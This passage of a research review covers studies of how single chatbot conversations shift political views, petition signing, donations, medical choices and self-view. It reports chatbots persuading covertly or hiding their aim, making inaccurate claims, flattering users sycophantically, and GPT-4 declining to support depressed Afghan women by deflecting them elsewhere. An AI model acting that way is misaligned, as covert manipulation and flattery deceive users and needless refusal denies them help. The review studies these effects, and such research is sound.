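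Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. Someone picked at random from the covert group therefore had about a 51% chance of ending up closer to the chatbot's side than someone picked at random from the ordinary group, compared with 50% if the covert argument had no effect. After the open conversation, the chance was about 60%. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the shifts were equivalent to 1 percentage point for the covert argument and 21 for the open conversation.

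This is awkward for the repeated-exposure assumption. If influence depended mainly on the number of sessions, eight weeks of them should have outdone one.

### Why this is not a clean test of one session against many

The groups differed in much more than the number of sessions. The covert chatbot could argue only when the policy came up, and somebody who uses a chatbot for recipes and spreadsheets may never mention economic policy in eight weeks. The average includes these people. If the chatbot had no effect on anyone who never raised the topic, then

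average effect = share of people who raised the topic × average effect on those people.

The abstract doesn't report how often the topic arose, so the average effect of 0.034 is compatible with a covert chatbot that persuades well when the topic comes up, but whose users seldom raise it. If one person in ten raised it, that average would mean an effect of 0.34 on those people, almost as large as the effect of the open conversation. If everyone raised it, covert argument barely worked.

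The open conversation was also more intense because it was entirely about the policy, while the covert chatbot had to fit its argument into answers to other requests.

The open conversation most likely did better despite being open. People tend to resist when they know somebody wants to change their mind, and at best knowing makes no difference. When Costello and colleagues told conspiracy believers beforehand that the AI would try to persuade them, their belief fell about as much as usual.

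Timing also affects the comparison, because the open conversation came at the end of the eight weeks. The abstract does not give how long afterwards people answered the final questions. If they answered straight away, 0.36 is an immediate effect that would have shrunk later. The covert figure is the effect that had built up over two months, minus the part that had already faded.

A fair test would give one group a single open conversation and another group several of the same kind, then question both groups the same length of time after their last conversation. Until someone runs that test, the experiment is good evidence that the number of sessions is a poor measure of influence, since weeks of use may include very little argument about any one topic, but it is much weaker evidence that repetition adds nothing.

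### What makes one political conversation persuasive

The effect of the open conversation is in line with earlier work. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers told the model which side to take. Conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. On a 100-point scale, people ended up on average 9.4 points closer to the model's side than a control group, and those who had disagreed at the start moved by 15.2 points.

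Some participants read a 200-word message written by a model instead of having a conversation. Conversation was 41% more persuasive than the message with GPT-4o and 52% more with GPT-4.5, so the message alone achieved about 70% of the conversation's effect with GPT-4o and about two thirds with GPT-4.5. This is somewhat less than the 79% in the similar comparison for conspiracy theories, but people in that comparison had first explained what they believed and why.

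Of the different persuasion instructions the researchers gave the models, concentrating on facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for "Be as persuasive as you can". Strategies that led a model to make more checkable claims were generally more persuasive, by about 0.3 points for each extra claim. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to use facts, and fewer than 10 otherwise. This would explain why a covert chatbot has difficulty persuading people, since it has little opportunity to present facts about economic policy to someone who wants help with a cover letter.

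Giving the model information about the person beforehand added only 0.4 points on average. Even without that information, the model could respond to whatever the person said in the conversation, so the experiment measured only what having it beforehand added. The result is therefore compatible with the idea that chatbots persuade conspiracy believers by addressing each person's own reasons for believing.

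Packing in more claims made the models less accurate. When GPT-4o was told to use facts, the share of its claims rated accurate fell from 78% to 62%. But the false claims do not seem to have been what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

Opinions about candidates are harder to move than opinions about policies. In 2025 a team led by Hause Lin published experiments in which voters chatted for about six minutes with a chatbot that supported one of the leading candidates. In the American experiment, with more than 2,000 participants, Trump supporters who talked to a chatbot favouring Kamala Harris moved almost four points out of 100 towards her, and Harris supporters moved a little more than two points towards Trump, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs*.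 The effects were larger in Canada and Poland. AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* puts the shift among Trump supporters at about four times the average effect of political advertisements in 2016 and 2020. Voters had probably heard most of the arguments about Trump already, so a chatbot could add less than it could on an obscure question of transport policy.

In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven newer models on 19,145 people and found that the models outperformed standard campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least.

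It is less clear whether a chatbot can strengthen a view that someone already holds. In Lin's experiments, voters became more committed to their candidate after talking to a chatbot that supported the same candidate. But *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports experiments on housing, immigration and economic policy in which conversations reduced people's confidence in their views for up to 21 days, and attempts to increase it failed. Both results could be right, because Lin's experiments measured support for a candidate and the others measured confidence in a belief.

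### Against professional persuaders

An effect of nine or ten points is hard to judge without knowing what a person could achieve in the same conversation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared several leading models with people of increasing skill and preparation on ten British policy questions. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes, and participants were not told whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

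| Human persuader | Effect compared with an unrelated chat (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, helped choose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. In coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations, but it remained more persuasive than they were.

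The AI lost its advantage over coached debaters when the researchers limited it to human message length and speed. The debaters took a minute and a half to write a message of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. With the limits in place, the difference in persuasiveness was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 either way, and the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups, human and AI, the number of claims predicted persuasiveness very closely. This suggests that AI's advantage comes from how much material it can deliver in a quarter of an hour, though long messages differ from short ones in other ways too.

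Participants were bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether participants felt that the persuader had "lied or made things up".

### How long the change lasts

Political opinions return toward their original position much faster than conspiracy beliefs did in the founding study. When Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues questioned people again a month after their conversations with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained. Lin's team also contacted voters again weeks later, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*, and AEI describes the changes as durable.

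The comparison with expert persuaders had the longest follow-up. In September 2026, the researchers questioned 2,782 of the participants again, five to ten months after their conversations.

| Persuader | Immediate effect (points) | Effect after 5–10 months (95% confidence interval) | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3) | 14% |
| Humans | 7.3 | 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9) | 5% |

A 15-minute conversation with an AI therefore had a small but detectable effect on people's opinions most of a year later. People were probably not still trying to please the researchers after so long. But the team had not preregistered this follow-up, and the lower end of the margin of error is close to zero.

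Canvassing is the usual benchmark for human conversations with lasting effects. In 2016 David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, who also worked on the eight-week experiment, published a study of doorstep conversations with voters in Miami. Canvassers spent about ten minutes asking people to think of a time when others had judged them for being different, which reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months. By contrast, the human persuaders in the AI comparison had no detectable effect left after five to ten months, but they were typing to strangers about policy, and the researchers followed up later.

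The doorstep method, *deep canvassing*, relies on personal stories and listening without judgement instead of a stream of facts. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues included it among the strategies they gave their models, and it persuaded people less than the plain instruction to be persuasive. They compared the two right after the conversation, so the result doesn't show whether deep canvassing by a chatbot would have a smaller initial effect that lasts longer.

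Changes in political opinion may fade faster than changes in conspiracy beliefs because people encounter challenges to their political opinions more often in daily life. Someone who has changed their mind about immigration will hear the opposing case in the news and from friends. Policy questions also usually have respectable arguments on both sides, so a person who hears the other side again has good reason to move back.

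These figures help with the timing problem in the eight-week experiment. If the 0.36 was an immediate effect and 36% to 42% of it lasted a month, about 0.13 to 0.15 would remain, roughly four times the covert effect of 0.034. If only 14% lasted, as after most of a year, about 0.05 would remain, which is hard to distinguish from the covert effect. The open conversation's advantage is therefore large for a few weeks but may be negligible in the long run.

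Fading is also the best support in this research for the repeated-exposure assumption, because an effect that shrinks by more than half in a month must be renewed to stay large. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues suggest that the consequences of AI persuasion may depend on how often people talk to AI, and they call for tests of whether further conversations sustain or add to the effect.

### Would anyone have the conversation?

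By contrast, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla argue from their results that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because researchers can assign participants to an openly persuasive conversation but a chatbot cannot force one on its users. A chatbot can argue covertly without the user's cooperation, but covert argument hardly worked.

The argument builds on an older distinction between receiving a message and accepting it, which Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) use in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. Experiments pay people to receive the message and then measure whether they accept it. Outside an experiment, most people never read even the first paragraph. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, cites an American campaign in which only 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied to its chatbot. According to Simon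 (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Chen and colleagues estimated that chatbots cost $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. That saving would not be enough to transform an election.

This argument is strong for campaigns that contact strangers, but weaker for people who ask a chatbot about politics. A person who types "how should I vote on the housing measure?" will receive the message and read it with some attention. They may also be undecided, and so easier to persuade than the average participant. The covert group in the eight-week experiment could include such people, since participants could raise the policy themselves. But the experiment covered one economic policy, and many more people might ask about an election in the week before they vote.

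People also seem willing to keep talking once they have started. Participants in the study by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues could leave after two turns and still be paid, but they stayed for an average of seven. They had come to earn money rather than to discuss politics, so this is only modest evidence about what they would do at home.

When users ask a chatbot about politics, its effect on their opinions depends largely on whether it takes a side. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compared models that only informed people with models told to argue for a position, and found that only the models told to argue had a detectable effect on opinions. For the models that only informed people, the estimate was precise enough to rule out the smallest effect the researchers considered important. However, *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), an experiment with about 600 people,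 found that spoken conversations changed opinions even when the model had no explicit instructions to persuade. The results could differ because of the topic, the use of speech or how neutral the models really were.

If the first result is closer to the truth, asking an ordinary chatbot for political advice is unlikely to change a person's views. The danger is that a developer or an operator could instruct the chatbot to favour one side, and users would then unknowingly have a conversation similar to the persuasive ones in the experiments.

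The argument about reach also concerns the effect on a whole population. If one user in a thousand has a persuasive conversation, the effect on an election is tiny, but that user's opinion may move as much as an experiment participant's did. The survey experiments remain the more relevant evidence for estimating how a single conversation affects the person who has it.

### A warning before the conversation

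A short warning appears to reduce the effect considerably. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Some participants first read a paragraph explaining that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, may emphasise one side of an issue, and can be prompted to persuade or manipulate. Everyone then talked to a model instructed to change their view, usually by arguing against it. They discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1 in the first experiment and one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5 in the second.

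The warning reduced the change in opinion by 48% (37% to 59%). Also telling people which way the model would argue did not significantly change this effect. Their general trust in AI did not fall significantly.

The "about half" figure depends somewhat on the averaging method. Orchinik and Rand calculated a percentage for each topic and then combined the percentages. On a 100-point scale, people who saw no warning moved by an average of 8.4 points (0.5 to 16.3), and the warning reduced that change by 2.1 points (0.7 to 3.4). That would be a reduction of about a quarter, although the 8.4 is very uncertain.

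In the conspiracy experiments, by contrast, announcing the AI's intention made no clear difference. Orchinik and Rand point out that warnings may affect factual beliefs and political attitudes differently. A believer who is shown good evidence about a plane crash can check it, whereas someone who hears one side of a housing debate can reasonably discount it on learning that the speaker was told to take that side. The conspiracy experiment was also small enough to miss a moderate reduction in the AI's effect.

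Participants read the warning just before the conversation and answered the questions just after it. Nobody has tested whether a notice read weeks earlier, when installing the app, would still protect people. People also can't learn from a warning which claims are false, so they may discount an accurate chatbot as much as a misleading one. Both experiments used a model that argued throughout the conversation, and nobody has tested whether the same warning would help someone notice a single argument slipped into an answer about something else.

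## Actions after one conversation: petitions, donations and personal advice

The experiments on political views measured people's opinions after a conversation. Other researchers have measured what people did, and the changes in behaviour do not follow simply from the changes in opinion.

### Signing a real petition

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults. Each participant got one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, electoral reform and the treatment of pigs. In the treatment group, the researchers instructed an AI model to get the person to sign without revealing this aim. In the control group, the model discussed a neutral subject such as recycling or artificial sweeteners. The conversations averaged 4.9 turns and seven minutes.

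Everyone then had the chance to sign. To do so, they had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, agree to receive updates from the campaign and click a button. The researchers counted only people who completed every step.

The conversation raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 points in the second.

In the first experiment, participants could also give part of a bonus payment to the organisation behind their petition. The treated group gave 8 pence more on average, or 4.9% of the bonus. They also put slightly more effort into a dull clicking task that raised money for the organisation, but that result depended on one petition, on child poverty.

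These actions were easy because the request came straight after the conversation, signing took little time, and participants were already being paid to take part. Nobody tested whether they would still have signed the next day. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues leave open whether a chatbot could change more demanding behaviour, such as getting vaccinated or sticking to a diet.

### Persuading people and getting them to act

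In the second experiment, the conversations raised support for the petition by 0.15 standard deviations. A study that measured only opinions would have found this small effect and missed the 20 extra signatures.

The two effects also seemed unrelated across versions of the chatbot. The first experiment tested 15 versions: five models, each with three kinds of instructions. The versions that raised support most were no better than the others at getting signatures (*r* = 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Across the second experiment's eight persuasion strategies, the correlation was 0.18.

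These correlations are weak evidence because they are based on only 15 and eight chatbots. Their 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the published figures, run from −0.47 to 0.55 and from −0.60 to 0.79, so the relationship could still be fairly strong. Because the correlations compare chatbots rather than people, they also don't show whether someone who changed their mind was more likely to sign.

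The results on information are better evidence that opinions and actions respond to different things. Support rose most in the versions where participants said they had learned most (correlations of 0.87 and 0.85 in the two experiments), but petition signing did not (−0.15 and −0.16). In the first experiment, telling the model to provide facts about the issue raised support by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for a random mix of other instructions. Signing rose by 12 points with the facts and 13 with the mix.

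In the second experiment, facts about the issue produced the fewest extra signatures of the eight strategies, though the increase was still 16.2 points. Helping the person plan when and how to sign, for example, produced an increase of 21.2 points, and leading them step by step from shared values to a pledge produced 20.6. Letting the model choose among all the techniques as it went along worked best, with an increase of 23.7 points.

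After the conversations, support for the petition rose mainly among people who had not backed it beforehand, while signing rose mainly among those who had. Someone who already opposes nuclear weapons may have little to learn from a chatbot about their dangers, but may never have got round to signing anything. A conversation can lead such a person to act without first changing their mind, which political scientists call *mobilisation*, as opposed to persuasion.

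### Donating a bonus

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found a bigger effect on giving in their study of AI and expert persuaders, described in the previous section. For the last experiment, they recruited 18 professional canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity Save the Children. Participants chatted by text with either a canvasser or Claude Opus 4.6, while a control group chatted about something non-political. Everyone could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity.

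The canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence compared with the control group (1.5 to 11.6), and the AI raised them by 21.3 pence (16.6 to 26.0). More people donated after talking to the AI than after talking to a canvasser, and those who donated gave more. The canvassers had to type their appeals, which probably put them at a disadvantage. The AI had instructions to explain concretely what a donation would achieve. In the petition experiment, the model was trying to get a signature rather than a donation, which may be why people gave so much less.

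About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants a new chance to donate. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on that decision. This matters less for a one-off act than for an opinion, because the money from the first decision had already gone to the charity, whatever the donors later thought about it.

### An adviser instead of a persuader

People who ask a chatbot for help with a decision usually want advice, and the chatbot has no instructions to push them towards a particular choice. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of conversation, also using a donation. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant,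 and some decided on their own.

People pledged an average of £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice. None of these differences was statistically significant. Compared with no advice, the margin of error for the AI runs from about £10 less to £1 more (calculated from the published test). The experiment was therefore too small to rule out a modest effect, but it does rule out an increase like the one for Save the Children, which would have been about £20 on this scale.

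| Charity or cause | What the AI had to do | Control condition | Outcome | Effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petitions, first experiment | Get a signature | Neutral chat | People who signed | +12.8 |
| Petitions, second experiment | Get a signature | Neutral chat | People who signed | +19.7 |
| Save the Children | Get a donation | Neutral chat | Share of £1 given | +21.3 |
| Against Malaria Foundation | Give advice | No conversation | Share of £97 pledged | −4.7 (not significant) |

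The AI's advice made little difference, even though participants rated the AI as much more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. It also wrote about eight times as many words.

One reason is that the AI mostly went along with what people already wanted to do. It affirmed the user's choice in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers, and never openly challenged it. This is an example of *sycophancy*, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter the user. When the researchers asked the same model to make the decision itself, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. Yet the amounts it suggested to users averaged £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90.

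A persuader pushes everyone in the same direction, so the individual changes shift the average. An adviser who starts from each person's own plan may lead one user to give more and another to give less, and these changes cancel out in the average. Most participants, however, stayed close to the amount they first had in mind. Advice may also make people surer of a decision without changing it.

The experiments also differed in other ways. People may think harder about £97 than about £1, even when they probably won't win it. None of these studies isolated the effect of the instructions, which would require giving the same model both roles for the same decision.

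### Following personal advice

A decision about a lottery prize is also unlike the problems people usually bring to a chatbot. For *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025), Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues recruited 2,302 people, a representative sample of the British public. Most had a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o about their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked to the same model about hobbies and interests. Two to three weeks later, about 95% of the participants answered questions about what they had done since.

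In the advice group, 75.6% said they had followed the chatbot's advice. In the control group, where the chatbot gave people tips about their hobbies, 59.5% said the same. The difference was about 16 points (10 to 22).

Neither the 75.6% nor the 16 points measures how much the conversation changed what people did. Someone the chatbot advised to walk more may already have been planning to, and people who said straight after the chat that they intended to follow the advice were much more likely to report following it. The two groups were also answering about different advice, and a walk may be easier to fit in than a new hobby. A better test would be to ask everyone about the same action, such as seeing a doctor, and compare people who had discussed it with people who had not. The answers were also self-reports from people who knew that the study was about advice.

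Still, people did not seem to be much more careful when more was at stake. Luettgau and colleagues used a language model to rate how consequential each piece of advice was, how hard it would be to reverse and how much time it would take. More than 60% of people said they had followed advice with high or very high ratings. Among people with the most severe problems, 62% had followed the advice, the lowest rate for any level of severity. Most participants brought fairly ordinary problems, so the stakes were high only in relative terms.

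Giving the model personal details beforehand raised the share of people who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. People were also more likely to follow the advice when the model flattered them more, but this came from an exploratory analysis, and the researchers did not vary the flattery. None of this required a relationship built up over time, although *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) found that people felt closer to a chatbot after five daily sessions of relationship advice.

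In the long run, the advice did not make people feel better than a chat about hobbies did. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem scored slightly lower on a combined measure of well-being than those who had discussed hobbies (0.09 lower, with a margin of error from 0.03 to 0.15). By the follow-up, the difference had gone. People who followed the advice reported larger gains in well-being, but this was just as true in the hobby group. People who follow advice may already have been readier to make changes. The study had no group without a conversation, so it can't show whether either kind of chat was better than no chat.

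It also provides little evidence about bad advice, because a second model screened every reply and replaced any that looked harmful before the participant could see it. The researchers checked the flagged replies by hand and judged 0.09% of all the chatbot's messages to be potentially harmful. Without the filter, 22 people (about 1%) would have seen at least one such message, and nobody knows whether they would have acted on it.

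By the follow-up, between 6 and 8% of participants had developed clinically relevant symptoms of depression or anxiety, or had become noticeably worse. The rates were very similar whether participants had received advice or talked about hobbies, so there is no sign that the advice was responsible.

### A question before seeing the doctor

Medical records avoid the problem of self-reports. *Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment at a large public hospital in Sichuan, China. When patients booked an appointment online, a computer randomly assigned them to receive a link to a medical chatbot or not, on average about a day before they saw the doctor. The main analysis covers 11,666 visits.

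Patients used the chatbot before only 17% of the visits for which they had a link, and their conversations averaged about 1.2 turns. Most described their symptoms and asked what was wrong. The chatbot attached a warning to about 70% of its mentions of ordinary medicines and about 90% of its mentions of antibiotics and traditional Chinese medicine, but when it brought up diagnostic tests, it recommended them without reservation 94.5% of the time. Chen and colleagues argue that this difference reflects developers' fear of legal liability, since recommending the wrong drug is a bigger risk for them than recommending an unnecessary test.

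The doctors' decisions shifted in the same direction. Among patients who had been sent the link, the share of visits that ended with a prescription fell 4.6 percentage points from about 87%, and the share that included a test rose 2.7 points from about 23%. If the link made no difference to the large majority who ignored it, using the chatbot cut prescriptions by about 27 points and raised testing by about 16. The changes occurred mostly among doctors who said they were open to what patients had learned elsewhere, which suggests patients influenced their doctors by passing on the chatbot's advice.

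Chen and colleagues looked at the same patients' new visits three to six months later. The chatbot link had expired after the original appointment. The effect on prescriptions had disappeared, but visits by patients who had been offered the chatbot were still 1.6 percentage points more likely to include a test. This is the most striking sign so far that one or two chatbot replies can change what a person does months later.

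The result was also only marginally significant, and Chen and colleagues call it suggestive. If it came entirely from the 17% who used the chatbot, the effect on them would have been about nine points, which is a lot to expect from one or two replies. Some of these patients may have gone on to use other AI tools. Others may have needed repeat tests because of something the first test found, in which case the conversation would have had a lasting consequence even if the patient's attitude hadn't changed for long.

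Another medical trial measured intentions but not behaviour. In *Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2025) studied 915 Americans aged 45 to 75 who had never been screened for bowel cancer. Some chatted with GPT-4.1, which used a counselling style meant to draw out their own reasons for change. Others read one message written by the same model, a leaflet by medical experts or, as a control, a short story.

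The chat raised people's intention to take a stool test within a year by 13.8 points more than the story did, on a 100-point scale. The single AI message raised it by 12.9 points and the experts' leaflet by 7.5. For colonoscopy, a more unpleasant procedure, neither AI format did better than the leaflet. Sehgal and colleagues asked about intentions immediately afterwards and did not check whether anyone took a test. Given the petition results, it would be risky to assume that the format that raises intentions most also gets the most people screened.

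### Three months of bromide

The best-known case of harm from a chatbot's health advice involves a 60-year-old man who went to an American emergency department because he thought his neighbour was poisoning him. He had no history of mental illness. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) reports that he became increasingly paranoid during his first day in hospital, began to hallucinate and tried to escape. His doctors detained him and gave him an antipsychotic drug.

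Blood tests suggested *bromism*, or bromide poisoning. The man's blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, and the upper limit of the normal range is 7.3. Doctors once prescribed bromide salts for insomnia and anxiety, and the resulting poisoning may have contributed to as many as 8% of psychiatric admissions in the early twentieth century.

He later explained that he had read about the dangers of table salt (sodium chloride) and noticed that the advice was always to cut down on sodium. He decided to experiment on himself by cutting out the chloride instead. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it in place of salt for three months. He recovered over three weeks in hospital and was still well two weeks after he left.

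The link between the bromide and his illness is solid, because the doctors measured it in his blood and he improved as it cleared. The chatbot's part is much less certain, because the doctors never saw the conversation. They inferred from the dates that he had used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0. They write that he had read that bromide can replace chloride, "though likely for other purposes, such as cleaning". He may have asked a general chemistry question and applied the answer to his food. Popular Science's *Man develops psychosis following ChatGPT's salt-free diet* reports this possibility, but Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* states as fact that the chatbot suggested the swap.

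The doctors tried to reproduce the answer by asking ChatGPT 3.5 what can replace chloride. The reply included bromide and noted that context matters, but it contained no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know, which a doctor would probably have asked. This shows that the man could plausibly have got the idea from ChatGPT, but not that the response he received advised eating bromide.

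He had also decided to give up chloride before he consulted the chatbot so, like the petition signers who already supported the cause, he did not need to be persuaded. He was already on a very restrictive diet and distilling his own water. He was looking for a substitute for salt, and he might have found the same one through a search engine.

It is also unknown whether he consulted ChatGPT about this once or repeatedly, so the case can't prove that a single session led to his poisoning. But once he had the idea and the sodium bromide, he could keep poisoning himself at every meal without using ChatGPT again.

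## How one conversation changes a person's view of themselves

A person's *self-view* is what they believe about themselves, such as their worth, their ability to change or whether they were right in a quarrel. Researchers can count signatures and prescriptions, but they mostly have to measure self-view with questionnaires. Experiments have tested both chatbots designed to improve self-view and chatbots that flatter the user.

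### Finding a painful belief and challenging it

The breakup chatbot overit tries to change how users see themselves in one conversation by getting them to question a painful belief, such as "I'll never find love again". Menzel and colleagues call this a *limiting belief*. They gave the model different instructions for each of the conversation's four phases.

A model instructed to both comfort and challenge people tends to only comfort them, because its training biases it towards agreement. To counter this, Menzel and colleagues made two separate requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5 at every turn. One produced the reply, using only the instructions for the current phase. The other checked the last three exchanges for milestones, such as whether the chatbot had challenged the belief and whether the user had put a new insight into words. Some participants found the chatbot's directness uncomfortable,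 while others valued it. If someone tells an ordinary chatbot about a breakup, it may comfort them without challenging them.

The chat reduced distress by 0.70 standard deviations more than surveys alone after a week, and by 0.26 more after about a month. But the trial did not measure whether people still held the painful belief. Its closest measure was a yes-or-no question about whether they had had a sudden insight. Chatbot users were 44 percentage points more likely to say yes straight after the session, and insight statistically accounted for about a third of the chatbot's effect. One participant wrote, "I had been carrying the blame for my failed relationship". The trial did not randomly assign insight, so people who were about to recover anyway may have been more likely to report one.

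Menzel and colleagues drew on the disputed theory of *memory reconsolidation*, which holds that recalling an emotional memory makes it changeable for a few hours, and that an experience that contradicts it during that time can permanently rewrite it. The more ordinary explanation is *reappraisal*, in which people learn to interpret an event differently but the old memory stays unchanged, so the old feeling may come back.

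The treated group's distress did not rebound within a month, which fits reconsolidation. But reappraisal can also have lasting effects, and 20 minutes of attention may have helped regardless of what the chatbot talked about. To test the theory, researchers could challenge some people's beliefs just after they recall the breakup, and challenge other people's beliefs many hours after recall, once the memory has settled. If reconsolidation is right, only the first group should change permanently.

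### A trait that people rate themselves

In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue*, Mahjabin and Baten (2026) tested a conversation about intellectual humility, the recognition that one's own beliefs may be wrong. Psychologists usually regard intellectual humility as a stable trait, and a five-week philosophy course that introduced students to the concept did not reliably increase theirs.

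The researchers randomly assigned 400 Americans to talk to GPT-4.1 for about 12 minutes, either about humility or about something unrelated, such as firefighters. In the humility chat, people spent four minutes explaining the idea in their own words, four applying it to scenarios, and then four coming up with situations where it would help. After each answer, people got a question from GPT-4.1 that built on what they had said.

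The increase in humility was 0.46 standard deviations larger than in the control group immediately afterwards, and 0.41 larger two weeks later. Both times, this difference was 0.19 points on a seven-point scale, about the same as each person moving one point on one of the six questions.

Mahjabin and Baten detected no decay, so people retained far more of the effect than after the breakup chat. But the margin of error on the change between the two measurements was 0.09 points either way, so nearly half the effect could have faded undetected. Most people did not clearly change. By a standard meant to exclude measurement noise, 14.5% of the treated group became humbler, compared with 4.5% of the controls.

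It is hard to know whether even these people really changed, because the six statements they rated were close to the three lessons the chatbot had just taught. For example, one statement was "I recognize the value in opinions that are different from my own", and one lesson was openness to opposing views. Some people may have scored higher because they had learned what a humble person would say. A two-week gap reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The lessons could also have lowered some scores, since someone who has just thought hard about humility may realise how little of it they have.

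Mahjabin and Baten argue that no good behavioural test of humility exists. Someone who stays polite in an argument may be humble, or may just dislike conflict. They add that people who score higher on humility questionnaires tend to seek out more information and more willingly acknowledge their limitations. That doesn't show that raising someone's score changes how they behave. In the petition experiments, the chats that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most people to sign.

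### A good listener and an unhelpful one

Sahab, Haqbeen and colleagues (2025), in *GPT Chatbots for Alleviating Anxiety and Depression*, tried two versions of GPT-4 in a study of 60 Afghan women who had reported moderate to poor well-being. Twenty women talked for an hour to a "supportive listener" version, told to be empathetic, avoid judgement and not prompt them to recall traumatic memories. Twenty talked to GPT-4 without these instructions, and twenty went on a waiting list. The researchers measured anxiety and depression on a 42-point scale the day before the chat and a week after it.

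| Group | Before | A week after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supportive listener | 19.65 | 17.05 | −2.60 |
| GPT-4 without instructions | 17.35 | 20.50 | +3.15 |
| Waiting list | 18.55 | 20.20 | +1.65 |

The women who used GPT-4 without instructions got significantly worse, which suggests that one chat can do harm. When women told this version they felt depressed, it replied that it was "unable to provide the help that you need" and recommended talking to a professional or someone they trusted. This advice is hard to follow in Afghanistan, where psychologists are scarce and asking for help carries a stigma.

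However, the women on the waiting list also got worse, though not significantly. The GPT-4 group worsened by 1.5 points more than the waiting list, with a margin of error from 2.0 points less to 5.0 points more (calculated from the published figures). The GPT-4 group had the lowest average at the start and finished at almost the same level as the waiting list. So the pilot does not establish that the chat did harm. There is better evidence that the supportive listener helped, since that group did better than the waiting list by 0.74 standard deviations, but groups of 20 are too small to estimate the size of the effect reliably.

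The supportive listener also had instructions not to comment on the women's decisions, even ones that seemed unwise, whereas overit challenged its users. Both appeared to help, which gives some reason to doubt that challenging a belief is essential, although the two trials involved very different people and problems.

### Towards therapy or away from it

People who feel better after talking to a chatbot might decide that they don't need a therapist. *A brief therapeutic conversation with AI decreases intentions to exclusively seek human therapy* reports two experiments with 1,175 people who described a personal challenge. Some then talked to GPT-4 Turbo acting as a psychotherapist and problem-solver, and others talked to the same model acting as a neutral interviewer. Those who talked to the "therapist" reported better mental health in relation to their challenge. They also became more willing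 to use AI for therapy and less willing to see a human therapist. However, the word "exclusively" in the title suggests that people may have become more open to alternatives without rejecting therapists.

*Could AI Tools Actually Help Us Feel Better?*, an INSEAD Knowledge article by one of the researchers involved, describes a study with the opposite result. People were more interested in traditional therapy after spending 8 to 10 minutes with a chatbot on an exercise, such as expressing gratitude to someone close or retelling their life as a "hero's journey". The article gives no figures and mentions no comparison group, so this result deserves less weight.

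Both results could be right. The first chatbot worked on the person's actual problem, which may have left less for a therapist to do. A gratitude exercise may instead show people what therapy is like without solving their problems.

One conversation can also affect how people feel about talking to friends and family. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 592 people discuss a personal situation with either a flattering or a neutral chatbot. The flattered group felt more strongly that they had already talked about the situation enough (an effect of 0.26). They also expected that it would take more effort to get a friend, partner or relative to understand them (0.18). These are small effects on expectations, and the experiment did not observe any later conversations with those people.

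### A chatbot that takes the user's side

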